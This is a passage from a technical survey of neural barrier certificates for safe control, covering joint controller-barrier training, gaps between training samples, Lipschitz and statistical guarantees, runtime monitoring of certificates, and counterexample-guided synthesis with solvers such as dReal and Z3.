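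To generate training data, the program lays a regular grid of states over the domain, the initial set and the unsafe set, and discards points that fall outside the set being sampled. It does not simulate trajectories.

Zhao and colleagues explain the method on a car that drives at constant speed 1 and should follow a straight line. This model is known as Dubins' car. Its state consists of the distance d from the line and the angle θ between the car's heading and the line, and it obeys

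ḋ = sin θ, θ̇ = −u.

The car starts within 1 unit of the line and within about 11 degrees of its direction. A state is unsafe if the car is more than 5 units away or has turned more than 90 degrees. The domain extends to 6 units and 126 degrees. A grid of 2⁸ × 2⁸ points (65,536 samples) covers the domain, with points spaced about 0.05 units apart in distance and 1 degree apart in angle.

### Three losses and a belt

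Each barrier condition becomes a penalty that is zero where a sample satisfies the condition and grows in proportion to the violation:

- L₁ = max(0, B(x) + ε₁) at samples of the initial set,
- L₂ = max(0, −B(x) + ε₂) at samples of the unsafe set,
- L₃ = max(0, Ḃ(x) + ε₃) at samples of the domain where |B(x)| ≤ ε₄.

The training loss is a weighted sum of these penalties over all samples. The tolerances ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ make the penalties stricter than the conditions themselves, to leave some slack for the states around each sample. With ε₃ = 0.01, for instance, a sample is penalized unless B falls there at a rate of at least 0.01. With ε₃ = 0, the loss doesn't even enforce the strict inequality at the samples, because Ḃ = 0 incurs no penalty.

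The constant ε₄ has a different role. It defines the belt |B| ≤ ε₄, which stands in for the boundary B = 0.

In their earlier work, Zhao and colleagues limited how steep B may become, so that the corners of any grid cell the boundary crosses should lie inside the belt. They estimated the steepest allowable gradient as ε₄/(δ√n), for n state variables and grid spacing δ. For Prajna's system this gives about 1.6 in one direction and 3.0 in the other, but in practice they allowed 6. Whenever the gradient exceeded the limit, the program halved the weights and scaled the biases to match, which cuts B to about a quarter of its value and barely moves the boundary. The published algorithm for joint training does not include this step.

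### How one gradient step changes both networks

L₁ and L₂ depend on B but not on the controller, so minimizing them changes only the barrier network. L₃ depends on both, since Ḃ = ∇B · f(x, π(x)). Gradient descent on L₃ changes the barrier network through ∇B and the controller through the dynamics f.

Consider a state of the car at d = 2 with a heading of 30 degrees, so that the car moves away from the line at a rate of 0.5. Suppose that near this state the barrier is B = ad + bθ − c with a = b = 1, that c places the state exactly on the boundary, and that the controller outputs w = 0.2. Then

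Ḃ = 0.5a − bw = 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

B is rising where it should fall, and with ε₃ = 0.01 the penalty is 0.31. The penalty's derivatives are 0.5 with respect to a, −0.2 with respect to b, and −1 with respect to w. One gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1, the rate Zhao and colleagues used for the car, gives a = 0.95, b = 1.02 and w = 0.3, which lowers Ḃ to about 0.17. The controller's change alone would have lowered it to 0.2, and the barrier's change alone to 0.27.

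The controller now steers harder back towards the line, and the boundary has tilted to suit the car's motion. In the real networks, the chain rule passes the same derivatives back to all the weights and biases.

The step also moves the boundary outwards at this heading, from d = 2 to about 2.09. B is now about −0.09 at the sampled state, so with ε₄ = 0.01 this sample is no longer in the belt and the next step works on others. If the boundary kept moving outwards, it would eventually reach unsafe samples, where L₂ would push it back.

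With these three losses alone, the controller learns only from samples in the belt, so anything it does well inside the safe region is a by-product of what it learned at the edge.

### From zero loss to a proof

Training stops when the loss is zero on every batch of samples. If this does not happen within a set number of passes through the data (100 for the car), the program starts again from new random values, up to a limit of five starts. A solver then receives the negation of the three conditions and searches the continuous state space for a state x such that

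- x is in the initial set and B(x) > 0, or
- x is in the unsafe set and B(x) ≤ 0, or
- x is in the domain, B(x) = 0 and Ḃ(x) ≥ 0.

If no such state exists, B is a barrier certificate for the trained controller.

The solver was the University of Freiburg's iSAT3, which accepts non-linear formulas, including those with functions such as sine. It works with boxes of states instead of single states. It uses interval arithmetic to compute lower and upper bounds on each expression over a box, discards boxes that cannot contain a solution, and splits the rest. It also returns solutions as a range of values for each variable (*isat3 manual*, 2014).

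The bounds are often wider than the true range. For x between 1.4 and 1.6, interval arithmetic gives a range of 0.36 to 1.16 for x² − x, although the true range is 0.56 to 0.96. Smaller boxes give tighter bounds, but Zhao and colleagues usually stopped splitting boxes at a width of 0.001. A condition that holds by a very small margin can therefore remain undecided.

To save time, they replaced Bent-ReLU and its slope with a few straight pieces before the check, each with an error interval wide enough to enclose the true curve. A proof for the pieces also holds for the original network, but the error intervals add a second source of slack and reduce the margin. In the earlier paper, four pieces kept the error in Bent-ReLU within 0.01.

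For the car, the first round of training used ε₄ = 0.01 and set the other three tolerances to zero. The loss reached zero, but verification failed. Zhao and colleagues do not report whether this pair of networks violated a condition or satisfied it too narrowly for iSAT3 to confirm. They raised ε₃ to 0.01 and continued training from the existing networks, and the new pair passed.

They call the method "verification-in-the-loop", but the only information training gets from the solver is that the check failed. Unlike Chang and colleagues' loop for Lyapunov functions, the training program never adds violating states to the samples. Larger tolerances tighten the requirement at every sample, including the many where nothing was wrong. They do help when a valid certificate has too little margin for an imprecise checker, a problem that extra samples may not fix. In *Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier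 Certificates for Continuous Systems*, Hanrui Zhao, Qi and colleagues later combined training with counterexamples to find barriers for given systems. Xia Zeng worked on both projects.

### When a large negative derivative is hard to verify

Raising ε₃ does not always help. The Lie derivative is a product of three factors,

Ḃ = ‖∇B‖ · ‖f‖ · cos φ,

where φ is the angle between the gradient of B and the direction of motion. B decreases when φ exceeds 90 degrees. But if the system moves fast, Ḃ can be far below zero even when φ is barely above 90.

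Suppose that ‖∇B‖ = 1, ‖f‖ = 100 and φ = 91 degrees. Then Ḃ is about −1.75, which satisfies L₃ even with a tolerance of 1. Now suppose the straight-line approximation leaves the direction of ∇B uncertain by 2 degrees. The solver then cannot rule out an angle of 89 degrees, which would make Ḃ about +1.75. A slower motion with ‖f‖ = 1 and φ = 120 degrees gives only Ḃ = −0.5, but the same uncertainty can raise it only to about −0.47.

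The barrier network can also meet a larger ε₃ by scaling up B, without any real improvement. Multiplying B by ten multiplies Ḃ by ten but leaves the boundary, the motion and the angle unchanged.

Zhao and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the normalised Lie derivative, which is just the cosine:

L₄ = max(0, Ḃ/(‖∇B‖ · ‖f‖) + ε₅) at samples in the belt.

Neither fast motion nor a steep barrier can satisfy this term. For a bicycle model, they used ε₅ = 0.35, which requires an angle of at least about 110 degrees at every sample in the belt.

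### Five systems

Besides the car, the test systems were an inverted pendulum, a Duffing oscillator (a damped spring that stiffens as it stretches), a bicycle that must stay upright, and an artificial example with three state variables. The networks for all five systems had the same small hidden layers. The times below are in seconds, measured on a laptop.

| System | State variables | Average training time | Verification time | Tolerances in the verified version, apart from the belt and stability terms |
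|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins' car | 2 | 26 | 8 | ε₃ = 0.01 |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 219 | 15 | ε₁ = 0.01, ε₃ = 0.02 |
| Duffing oscillator | 2 | 219 | 5 | none |
| Bicycle | 3 | 766 | 1,345 | ε₃ = 0.35, ε₅ = 0.35 |
| Artificial example | 3 | 891 | 6,071 | ε₁ = ε₂ = 0.01, ε₃ = 0.15, ε₅ = 0.1 |

The two time columns measure different stages. In their short conference version, Zhao and colleagues say that the 26 seconds for the car is the average of five initial training runs, before any tolerance was raised, and that the 8 seconds is the time taken to check the final networks. The table leaves out retraining with larger tolerances and failed checks, so producing a verified controller took longer than the table shows.

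All 25 initial runs reached zero loss, though seven had to restart at least once. How long a run took depended heavily on luck. On the artificial example, the fastest run took 241 seconds, and the slowest took 2,522 seconds and three restarts.

Verification took much less time than training for systems with two state variables, but longer than training for those with three. The artificial example took the longest, at an hour and 41 minutes. Its dynamics are simpler than the bicycle's, with no sines or cosines, so the form of the equations does not explain the extra time. Its smaller margins may have forced the solver to split more finely. Adding one state variable raised the verification time from seconds to between 22 minutes and almost two hours, for networks with at most ten hidden neurons.

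The Duffing oscillator was the only system whose networks passed without larger tolerances. For the bicycle, Zhao and colleagues simplified the equations by hand, replacing the real input, the rate at which the handlebar turns, with a new variable. The network outputs this variable, and a formula converts it to the handlebar rate.

In all five problems, the unsafe set fills the whole outer layer of the domain, so the certificates have no gap at the domain's edge.

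### A safe car that stays off the path

The verified car controller was safe but did not follow the path well, because its training required only safety. In a simulation from d = −1 and θ = −0.19, the car ended up far from the path, though still within the 5 units allowed.

Zhao and colleagues first increased the safety margin. They raised ε₂ to 0.8, so B had to be at least 0.8 at every unsafe sample, and widened the belt to 0.05. The resulting controller also passed verification and kept the car closer to the line, but the car still settled more than 0.5 units from it.

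A car that drives parallel to the line at a constant distance has ḋ = 0 and θ̇ = 0, so in these coordinates it is standing still. Two further losses use this fact:

- L₅ = max(0, ε₆ − ‖f(x, π(x))‖) at samples further than ε₇ from the target state,
- L₆ = max(0, ‖f(x, π(x))‖ − ε₈) at the target itself.

L₅ penalises the closed-loop system for standing still away from the target, and L₆ penalises it for moving when it is at the target. Both depend only on the controller, and L₅ uses samples from almost the whole domain, so the controller receives a training signal well inside the safe region. With ε₆ = 0.05, ε₇ = 0.1 and ε₈ = 0.001, the simulated car returned to the line and stayed there. A smaller ε₇ made it settle sooner but overshoot more. With some tuning, the results were comparable to those of LQR, which is modest given that the network can represent far more than a linear controller.

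These terms encourage stability but don't guarantee it. A car that weaves across the line forever satisfies L₅ because it never stands still, and it can also satisfy L₆. The solver checks only the barrier conditions, and it has to check them again after any such retraining. For the two systems with three state variables, the networks that passed verification had already been trained with L₅ and L₆.

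The last addition was a limit on the input. Replacing the controller's output z with c · max(−1, min(1, z)) keeps each input between −c and c. Zhao and colleagues trained a car controller with c = 3. Since the limit is part of the network, the barrier has to be valid for the limited controller. The limit is piecewise linear, so the solver can handle it more easily than a smooth limit such as the hyperbolic tangent.

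### Joint training without a solver

Jin and colleagues trained the controller with two certificates at once, a barrier for safety and a Lyapunov-like function for convergence to a goal set. Both certificates were networks with two hidden layers of hyperbolic tangent neurons. In all their experiments, the controller, which they describe as a neural network, was a single linear layer, u = Kx, so training adjusted only the entries of the matrix K.

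Their barrier condition is the relaxed one with α = 1, imposed over the whole domain, so they need no belt.

Jin and colleagues first trained a controller for a cart-pole, a pole hinged to a moving cart, with only the Lyapunov-like function. All five simulated trajectories approached the goal, but four passed through unsafe states on the way. After training with both the Lyapunov-like function and the barrier, trajectories from the same five starting states reached the goal and avoided the unsafe set. Experiments with a pendulum showed the same difference. They also trained controllers for a vehicle following a path and for a drone moving in a vertical plane. The drone system has six state variables, twice as many as any system that Zhao and colleagues verified.

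The loss does not penalize every violation, because it averages over the samples before applying the ReLU. For example, if B is −1 at three samples of the initial set and 2 at a fourth, the fourth violates the condition, but the average is −0.25, so the penalty is zero. Zhao and colleagues apply the ReLU at each sample before summing, which would give a penalty of 2.

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a small loss does not establish the conditions, so they also check them on a grid. This is sound in principle. If a function changes by at most L per unit of distance, and every state lies within τ of a grid point, then a value below −Lτ at every grid point proves that the function is negative everywhere. But they use only 500 points per set and a fixed margin of 0.0001, and they report no value for L. On the pendulum's 2π-by-10 domain, 500 evenly spread points leave some states about 0.25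 away from the nearest one. The margin would suffice only if L were at most 0.0004, which would make the function almost flat. For the drone, 500 points amount to fewer than three along each of the six axes. The evidence that these controllers are safe therefore comes from simulated trajectories, whereas Zhao and colleagues' controllers have a proof that covers every state in the domain.

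## 2020–2025: Certificates trained on samples, and what lies between the samples

A barrier condition has to hold at every state, but a function that satisfies it at two neighbouring samples may still violate it between them. Training on samples alone is therefore unsound, meaning that it can accept a false certificate. Between 2020 and 2025, some groups solved this problem by proving a bound on how much the condition's value can change between samples. Others settled for probabilistic guarantees, or trained controllers without a proof for systems with thousands of state variables.

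### How a violation escapes the samples

Suppose that a condition requires c(x) < 0 for every x from 0 to 1, and that training has produced

c(x) = −0.1 + 0.2 · exp(−((x − 0.5)/0.01)²).

With samples every 0.2 from 0 to 1, c is −0.1 at all six points and the loss is zero. But c(0.5) = +0.1, and the condition fails within about 0.008 of this midpoint, on 1.7 per cent of the interval.

A hundred random samples would miss this stretch about 19 per cent of the time. A miss becomes much more likely with more variables. In a six-dimensional cube with sides of 1, a spike of the same width fills about two parts in a trillion of the volume, and even a billion random samples would almost certainly miss it.

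Training can only sample points near the boundary B = 0, so adding more of them helps but still leaves gaps. *Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Navigation* (2024) describes a barrier network for robots among obstacles, trained for 100 passes without additional boundary samples and then for 250 passes with them. The trained barrier still had the wrong sign at 0.084 per cent of the obstacle states evaluated.

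Averaging can hide violations at the samples themselves, as in Jin and colleagues' loss. Even if the loss penalizes each sample separately, a mean of 0.00001 over 10,000 samples could come from a single violation of 0.1, as large as the spike's.

Simulated tests often miss the same states as training because they usually draw their starting points the same way. A solver's result doesn't depend on how those points are drawn. The solver that Zhao and colleagues used did not accept their first networks for the car, although the loss had reached zero.

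### Closing the gap with a Lipschitz constant

A grid check like Jin and colleagues' becomes a proof if c changes by at most L per unit of distance and the margin is large enough for the spacing. On a regular grid with spacing s in n dimensions, the states furthest from the grid points are the centres of the cells, at a distance of s√n/2. If c ≤ −ε at every grid point, then at every other state

c(x) ≤ −ε + L · s√n/2.

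The grid therefore rules out violations between samples if ε ≥ L · s√n/2. The spike has L ≈ 17, so a spacing of 0.2 would require a margin of about 1.7, but the samples have only 0.1. With that margin, the spacing would have to be at most 0.0117. A grid that fine always has a point in the violating stretch, which is 0.0167 wide.

The number of grid points grows very quickly with the number of state variables. With L = 10, ε = 0.01 and a domain with sides of length 2, the grid needs 1,000√n points along each side:

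| State variables | Grid points | Time at a billion checks per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 million | 0.002 seconds |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 4.4 hours |
| 6 | 2 × 10²⁰ | about 7,000 years |

Doubling the margin or halving L divides the count by 2ⁿ, which is 64 for six variables. Scaling up B doesn't reduce the count, because L grows in proportion to the margin. Training has to produce a barrier whose margin is large relative to its steepness.

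A single Lipschitz bound L also has to hold at the steepest point in the domain. *Learning Hybrid Control Barrier Functions from Data* (2020) instead uses a separate bound in the neighbourhood of each sample, an idea that bound propagation later took much further. For neural networks, the method turns its constraints into penalties so that ordinary gradient descent can be used. The optimiser may violate one constraint to reduce the penalty on another, so the guarantee applies only if the trained network satisfies the original constraints.

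### Training with a limit on L

Tayal, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning a Formally Verified Control Barrier Function in Stochastic Environment*, built the covering argument into training. They credit Anand and Zamani (2023) with doing this earlier for noise-free discrete-time systems with unknown equations. In continuous time, limiting the slope of B is not enough, because the third barrier condition also contains the gradient of B, which can change quickly even where B is nearly flat.

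Tayal and colleagues use a barrier network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons. The gradient of such a network is also a network with one hidden layer, whose activation function is the derivative of the original one. The same kind of matrix inequality on the weights can therefore limit how fast both B and its gradient change. A penalty that grows without bound as the weights get close to violating the inequality keeps it satisfied.

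The program also trains a number ψ, an upper limit on all three conditions at the samples. If every state lies within r of a sample, the conditions hold everywhere once

L · r + ψ ≤ 0.

Training continues until this inequality holds, the weights are within their limits and no sample exceeds ψ. For an inverted pendulum, L was 2.4, r was 0.00016 and ψ was −0.00042. L · r is 0.00038, so the inequality holds. With two state variables, a regular grid this fine would have about 48 million points.

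In the second example, a car with three state variables must avoid a pedestrian. L was 4, r was 0.01 and ψ was −0.04002. The certified region covered 77.6 per cent of the state space, compared with 11.8 per cent for an earlier method.

The proof depends on L being a true upper bound, and for the car this is doubtful. The third condition multiplies the gradient of B by the closed-loop dynamics, so by the product rule its Lipschitz constant must include the slope of B times the Lipschitz constant of the closed loop. The published formula omits this term, though it also counts the noise term twice, which partly compensates. In the pendulum example, the omission is probably harmless because the slope limit is only 0.01. For the car, the slope limit is 1 and the inequality has almost no slack, and the corrected bound exceeds what the inequality allows once the car steers.

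Tayal and colleagues also conclude that their condition keeps a system with continuous random noise in the safe set. The running example ẋ = −x with B = x² − 2.25 satisfies their condition everywhere when a little of this noise is added, but a rare run of noise will eventually carry the state past 1.5. The covering argument can show that the condition holds at every state, but for noisy systems, meeting the condition does not make safety certain.

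### Using the samples as corners

*Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues, 2025) describes the covering argument as arguably the most popular way to get a guarantee in one pass, without alternating between training and verification. The paper's method needs fewer samples than covering does. It connects the samples into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and makes B linear on each one. ReLU networks are also piecewise linear, so the result is equivalent to some ReLU network.

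The method works in discrete time. At each corner x of a triangle, some sampled input must lead to a next state x⁺ with

B(x⁺) − γB(x) + bLd < 0.

Here b bounds the slope of B, L is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, and d is the size of the triangle, including the differences between the inputs used at its corners. Inside the triangle, B(x) is exactly a weighted average of its values at the corners, so only the term for the next state needs an error allowance, which is bLd. Because d is set separately for each triangle, the samples can be sparse where the margin is large.

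The value of γ ≥ 0 may differ from triangle to triangle. Where B is negative, any such γ forces the next value of B below zero. Where B is positive, a large γ leaves the condition with almost no effect, which is acceptable because states outside the safe set do not have to meet it. The optimiser can therefore determine the boundary of the safe set and which condition applies at the same time.

Strong and colleagues set the corner values directly, under hard constraints, by solving a series of convex problems. Their method needs only L and a list of observed one-step transitions, not the equations of motion. Their examples have two state variables. Triangulations, like grids, need many more pieces as variables are added, so although the method reduces the work, the work still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

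### Barriers for a thousand drones

The strongest argument for training without a proof is that robots often have more variables than any grid can cover. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates*, trained controllers and barriers together for groups of drones with eight state variables each. The grid in the example above would need about 4 × 10⁵⁷ points to cover the 16 variables of just two drones. A barrier for the joint state of 1,024 drones would have 8,192 inputs.

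Qin and colleagues instead give each drone i its own barrier Bᵢ, which depends on the states of the drone and its neighbours. A drone observes others within ten times the safe distance. If every drone starts with Bᵢ ≤ 0 and every Bᵢ satisfies the barrier conditions, no two drones ever come too close. They prove this by taking the largest Bᵢ as a barrier for the whole group.

Since the number of neighbours changes, the network has to accept a variable number of inputs in any order. It passes each neighbour's state through the same layer and keeps the largest value of each output across neighbours. If two neighbours produce (3, 1) and (2, 5), the result is (3, 5) in either order, and a third neighbour that produces (1, 4) leaves it unchanged.

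The loss penalises each sample that does not satisfy a barrier condition with a margin of at least 0.01. Another term keeps the controller close to a classical one that flies to the goal. The rate of change of Bᵢ depends on how the neighbours move, so the program estimates it from the change in Bᵢ between two successive time steps. The samples come from simulations that use the current controller, with random actions 5 per cent of the time. Training therefore concentrates on states that the drones visit, and the samples change as the controller changes.

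At run time, the program checks the third condition at the current state. If the condition fails, the program adjusts the control input by gradient descent until the condition holds or the program reaches its iteration limit. Qin and colleagues trained with eight drones and copied the networks to control larger groups, with these safety rates:

| Environment and method | 8 drones | 32 drones | 1,024 drones |
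|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, with adjustment | 0.9999 | 0.9987 | 0.9956 |
| Maze, without adjustment | 0.9999 | 0.9869 | 0.9741 |
| Tunnel, with adjustment | 0.9998 | 0.9988 | 0.9946 |
| Tunnel, without adjustment | 0.9992 | 0.9866 | 0.9727 |

With 32 drones, reinforcement learning and a model-based planner did considerably worse than the learned barrier, although the reinforcement learning methods trained on about a thousand times as much data. A 32-drone run with the learned barrier took about 200 seconds, while Qin and colleagues estimate that an earlier method with a handcrafted barrier would take more than 70 hours.

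The safety rate is the average share of time that a drone spends at a safe distance from the others, not the share of flights without an incident. A safety rate of 0.9956 means that between four and five of the 1,024 drones are too close to another at a typical moment. The safe distance equals the diagonal of a box around the drone, so two drones can be too close without colliding.

The frequency of the adjustments shows how far these barriers are from being certificates. In the maze, the program had to adjust the input in 9.6 per cent of steps with eight drones, the number used in training, and in 16.6 per cent with 1,024. The learned controller violated the third condition in all of these steps. The drones still stayed apart almost all the time, but the barrier theorem does not explain why, because its assumptions did not hold. Qin and colleagues say they cannot guarantee complete safety,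 since conditions that hold on all training samples may fail in tests.

Other work made the same trade-off. In 2021, Dawson, Qin and colleagues trained robust Lyapunov-barrier functions, which Tayal and colleagues list among methods that leave verification to a separate step after training. Dawson, Gao and Fan later wrote the survey *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*. GCBF+ (2025) is among the methods that represent agents and their neighbours as a graph and train a barrier on it. In *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026) object that the graph approach lacks formal verification and does not account for cooperation between agents.

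### What the probabilities refer to

Between a proof and a test score lies a statistical guarantee. Suppose that training is over, so that the controller and the barrier are fixed. Someone then draws N fresh states independently from a chosen distribution and finds no violation. If the probability of drawing a violating state were ε or more, this clean result would occur with a probability of at most

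(1 − ε)^N.

For N = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, this is about 0.00004. Here ε is the limit on the share of violating states, weighted by the chosen distribution, and 0.00004 is the risk that the 1,000 draws were so unrepresentative that the limit is wrong.

This formula does not depend on the number of variables, so about 14 million clean samples are enough to limit the share of violating states to one in a million, with a one-in-a-million risk of error, whether the system has two variables or sixty. By comparison, the grid needed 2 × 10²⁰ points for a system with six variables.

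The states must be fresh, because training has already fitted the network to the old ones. The scenario approach, a theory of optimisation under sampled constraints, can reuse the samples that determined the solution, but it needs more of them. For a convex problem with d adjustable parameters, (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d) samples suffice, where β is the risk of error. *A Barrier-Based Scenario Approach to Verify Safety-Critical Systems* (2022) applies this approach to barriers. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the classical bound does not cover it. The bound applies if the network stays fixed and the samples determine only one number, such as the worst value ψ.

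Conformal prediction allows some sampled states to violate the condition. It sorts the values of c at N fresh states and chooses the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. With probability at least 1 − ε, the next state drawn from the same distribution has a value no higher than the chosen value. With 999 states and ε = 0.01, the chosen value is the 990th smallest, so the 99 per cent guarantee still holds if up to nine states violate the condition.

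This probability covers the random draw of both the 999 states and the next one. For any particular set of 999, the true share of satisfying states may be below 99 per cent, typically by a few tenths of a point. CP-NCBF (2025) applies conformal prediction to neural control barrier functions, and *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) covers the use of conformal prediction more widely in control.

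Both guarantees concern single states drawn at random, and a small share of the states can still be a sizeable region. In a six-dimensional domain with sides of length 2, one millionth of the volume is enough to fill a ball of radius 0.15. A closed loop also doesn't visit states at random. If the violating region lies on the boundary of the safe set, at the end of a path that the closed loop often follows, many trajectories may leave the safe set there.

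Sampling whole trajectories avoids this problem. Qin and colleagues prove a bound of this type, showing that with high probability over the training trajectories, a new trajectory from the same distribution rarely violates the barrier conditions. The bound requires every training trajectory to satisfy the conditions with a margin, and it contains an unspecified constant, so it gives no numerical limit on violations for their drones. It also doesn't carry over from groups of eight drones to groups of 1,024, whose trajectories come from a different distribution.

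If the goal is a probability per trajectory, a barrier is not strictly necessary. A thousand independent simulated flights without a collision support the same kind of statement through the formula above, for flights of the simulated length. A barrier can guarantee safety for all time, but only if its conditions hold at every relevant state, which sampling cannot establish.

### Watching the certificate at run time

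Some violations show up only in operation, especially if the real system differs from the model. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, test the certificate while the system runs. They consider systems with random disturbances and scale B differently. B is never negative, is at least 1 outside the safe set, and must not rise in expected value from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, the probability of ever leaving the safe set is at most the starting value of B.

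The monitor keeps a score M, which starts at 1. At each step it multiplies M by 1 + λδ, where δ is the change in B and λ ≥ 0 is a weight fixed before the step. If the certificate is valid, M cannot grow on average, and by Ville's inequality it ever reaches 1/p with probability at most p. For p = 0.05, the monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 20.

The choice of λ determines how quickly the monitor reacts. With λ = 1/B, the score is the current value of B divided by its starting value. A run that starts at B = 0.1 then triggers the alarm only at B = 2, possibly well after the system has left the safe set. Cao and colleagues instead raise λ when B has recently been rising and set it to zero when B has been falling. Evaluating the barrier and updating the monitor took 0.43 milliseconds per step on a robot policy that turns camera images and verbal instructions into actions. A preset intervention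 after each alarm reduced the number of unsafe runs.

If the certificate is valid, p is the risk of a false alarm in one run. It is not the probability of an accident, and it does not limit the risk of missing a bad certificate. A system can move towards the unsafe region without an alarm if B behaves as the certificate allows. The score also restarts with each run, so even with a valid certificate the monitor may raise an average of up to five false alarms in 100 runs. To keep the risk of any false alarm in 100 runs below 5 per cent, p must fall to 0.0005, and the monitor then reacts only when the score reaches 2,000.

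Data from a monitor can also help repair the networks. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2025) monitor learned certificates in continuous-time systems without randomness, to detect or predict violations, and use the recorded data to retrain the networks offline. The repair covers the violations that occurred or were predicted, but the retrained networks may have new ones elsewhere. Cao and colleagues point out that for systems with random disturbances, even repeated testing and retraining on counterexamples cannot guarantee that the new certificate is valid everywhere.

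## 2021–2026: Solvers that return counterexamples to the trainer

In their joint training, Zhao and colleagues did not use the violating states that a solver can return. Most later tools built on such solvers add these states to the training data, as Chang and colleagues had already done for stability.

This scheme, counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), comes from software engineering, where a learner guesses a program and a checker looks for inputs on which the program fails. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes its output for physical systems as a two-part proof. The first part is a rule that mathematicians prove once, such as the theorem that a function with the three barrier properties guarantees safety. The second is a certificate, here a trained network that satisfies the rule, and each new system needs its own.

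### The loop step by step

1. Sample states from the domain, the initial set and the unsafe set.
2. Train the barrier, and the controller if there is one to train, until the loss on the samples is zero.
3. Ask a solver for any state in the continuous domain that violates a condition.
4. If the solver returns a state, add it and some randomly chosen neighbours to the samples, and go back to step 2.
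5. If the solver shows that no such state exists, stop.

When the loop stops, the certificate is valid for the whole domain because step 3 has checked every state in it. The proof depends only on that last check, so it holds however crude the samples, loss or optimiser were.

In *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a barrier with four hidden neurons on 1,000 states of a discrete-time system with two state variables and no controller. The first candidate was positive on part of the initial set and too low on part of the unsafe set. The solver dReal returned a counterexample, and the program added 20 points within 0.1 of it and retrained at half the learning rate. The second candidate passed. For a polynomial system, the loop took seven rounds.

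### How the loop can fail

The loop is not guaranteed to stop. The domain contains infinitely many states, so there can always be another counterexample. The chosen network may be too small to represent any valid barrier, or no barrier may exist. In the running example ẋ = x + u with inputs limited to 0.9, every controller fails, so the loop would run until someone stopped it. Because the loop can run out of time for any of these reasons, a timeout does not show that a system is unsafe.

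Training can also fix one counterexample while leaving violations near it. Suppose the input limit is 1.2 and training has put the boundary at |x| = 1.3, where the actuator is too weak to hold the state. The solver returns x = 1.3. If the loss penalises Ḃ only in the belt |B| ≤ 0.05, moving the boundary to just under 1.281 takes this state out of the belt and brings the loss back to zero. The solver then returns a state on the new boundary. Moving the boundary below 1.2, where valid boundaries begin, takes five such rounds. The boundary could equally well move outwards, where the violation is worse.

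With 20 extra neighbours spread evenly from 1.2 to 1.4, any boundary in that range has several violating samples in its belt, so moving the boundary slightly no longer helps. Mandal and colleagues add neighbours so that training changes the networks over a whole neighbourhood instead of at one point. They also cut the learning rate by a factor of 50 after the first round to keep the networks from overfitting to the counterexamples.

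Retraining to fix a violation in one place can also undo an earlier fix, because each weight of a network affects its output over much of the state space. Keeping old counterexamples in the training data guards against this at those states, but not at the states between them, so the solver has to recheck all the conditions over the whole domain after every round.

### Exact answers and answers up to a tolerance

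The solver Z3 gives exact answers for polynomial formulas, so any counterexample it returns does violate the condition. But it cannot handle sines, exponentials or hyperbolic tangents, which rules out many physical systems and most smooth networks. Designers who use Z3 therefore give their networks polynomial activations, such as squares.

dReal accepts all of these functions but gives an asymmetric answer. Either it proves that no violation exists, or it reports a violation up to a tolerance δ, an answer known as δ-sat. The second answer means only that a weakened formula has a solution, in which every equation and inequality may be off by δ.

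If the running example again has an input limit of 1.2 and the boundary is at |x| = 1.1999, Ḃ at the boundary is about −0.00024, so the barrier is valid. With δ = 0.001, dReal may still return a boundary state as a counterexample, because −0.00024 is within 0.001 of zero. With δ = 0.0001, it must confirm the condition, because even the weakened formula has no solution. A smaller δ settles more cases but usually takes longer.

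The proof remains sound when dReal returns a spurious counterexample, because dReal never accepts a false certificate. The counterexample can even help training by pushing the networks towards a larger margin. The drawback is an extra round or a valid certificate being discarded.

### Barriers for given systems

*Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate, 2020; conference version 2021) presents the first barrier certificates trained with counterexamples from a solver. It trains a barrier for a fixed closed-loop system and does not learn a controller.

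The usual loss stops changing the network once every sample satisfies its condition, however narrowly, and the solver easily refutes such candidates. Peruffo and colleagues therefore added a small, capped reward for satisfying the conditions by more than the minimum. They also found that penalising violations near the boundary led training to produce barriers with no samples near it. Their loss instead rewards samples near the boundary where B decreases and does not penalise those where it rises.

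The solver first checks the conditions on the initial and unsafe sets, which is quick, and checks the Lie derivative condition only if both pass. When it finds a violation, the program scatters points around it and moves each one along the gradient to increase the violation.

Four of the eight test problems came from Zhao and colleagues' earlier work on barriers for fixed systems. For the aircraft that steers around an obstacle, the new method trained for 20 seconds on 500 samples and took 0.01 seconds to verify the result. The older method trained for 3,165 seconds on about two million samples and took 1,003 seconds to verify the result on faster hardware.

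That gap came from using far fewer samples and from polynomial networks that are easy for a solver to analyse. Counterexamples cannot explain it, because the first candidate passed, as it did in each of 100 repeated runs. Only the hybrid system, which switches between two sets of equations, needed more than two rounds. It took eight in the main experiment and between one and ten in the repeated runs.

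Peruffo and colleagues also used Z3 to check the candidate barriers that sum-of-squares programming had produced for five of the eight problems. Z3 confirmed one, refuted one, and timed out after 60 seconds on each of the other three. Peruffo and colleagues attribute the timeouts to coefficients with many digits and very different sizes. A numerical optimiser can therefore report success for a barrier that is false or hard to check.

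The largest problems had four, six and eight state variables, with total checking times of 0.17, 1.3 and 75 seconds. They are easier than their size suggests, because the equations of motion contain no products or powers and the two-neuron networks have linear activations, which makes each barrier a plane. The six- and eight-variable problems, as published, also place the unsafe ball outside the domain. With eight variables, the ball's centre is 5.7 from the origin, while the domain has a radius of 4. Unless this is a misprint, a trajectory would have to leave the region that the proof covers before it could reach the unsafe set.

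### Fossil and Fossil 2.0

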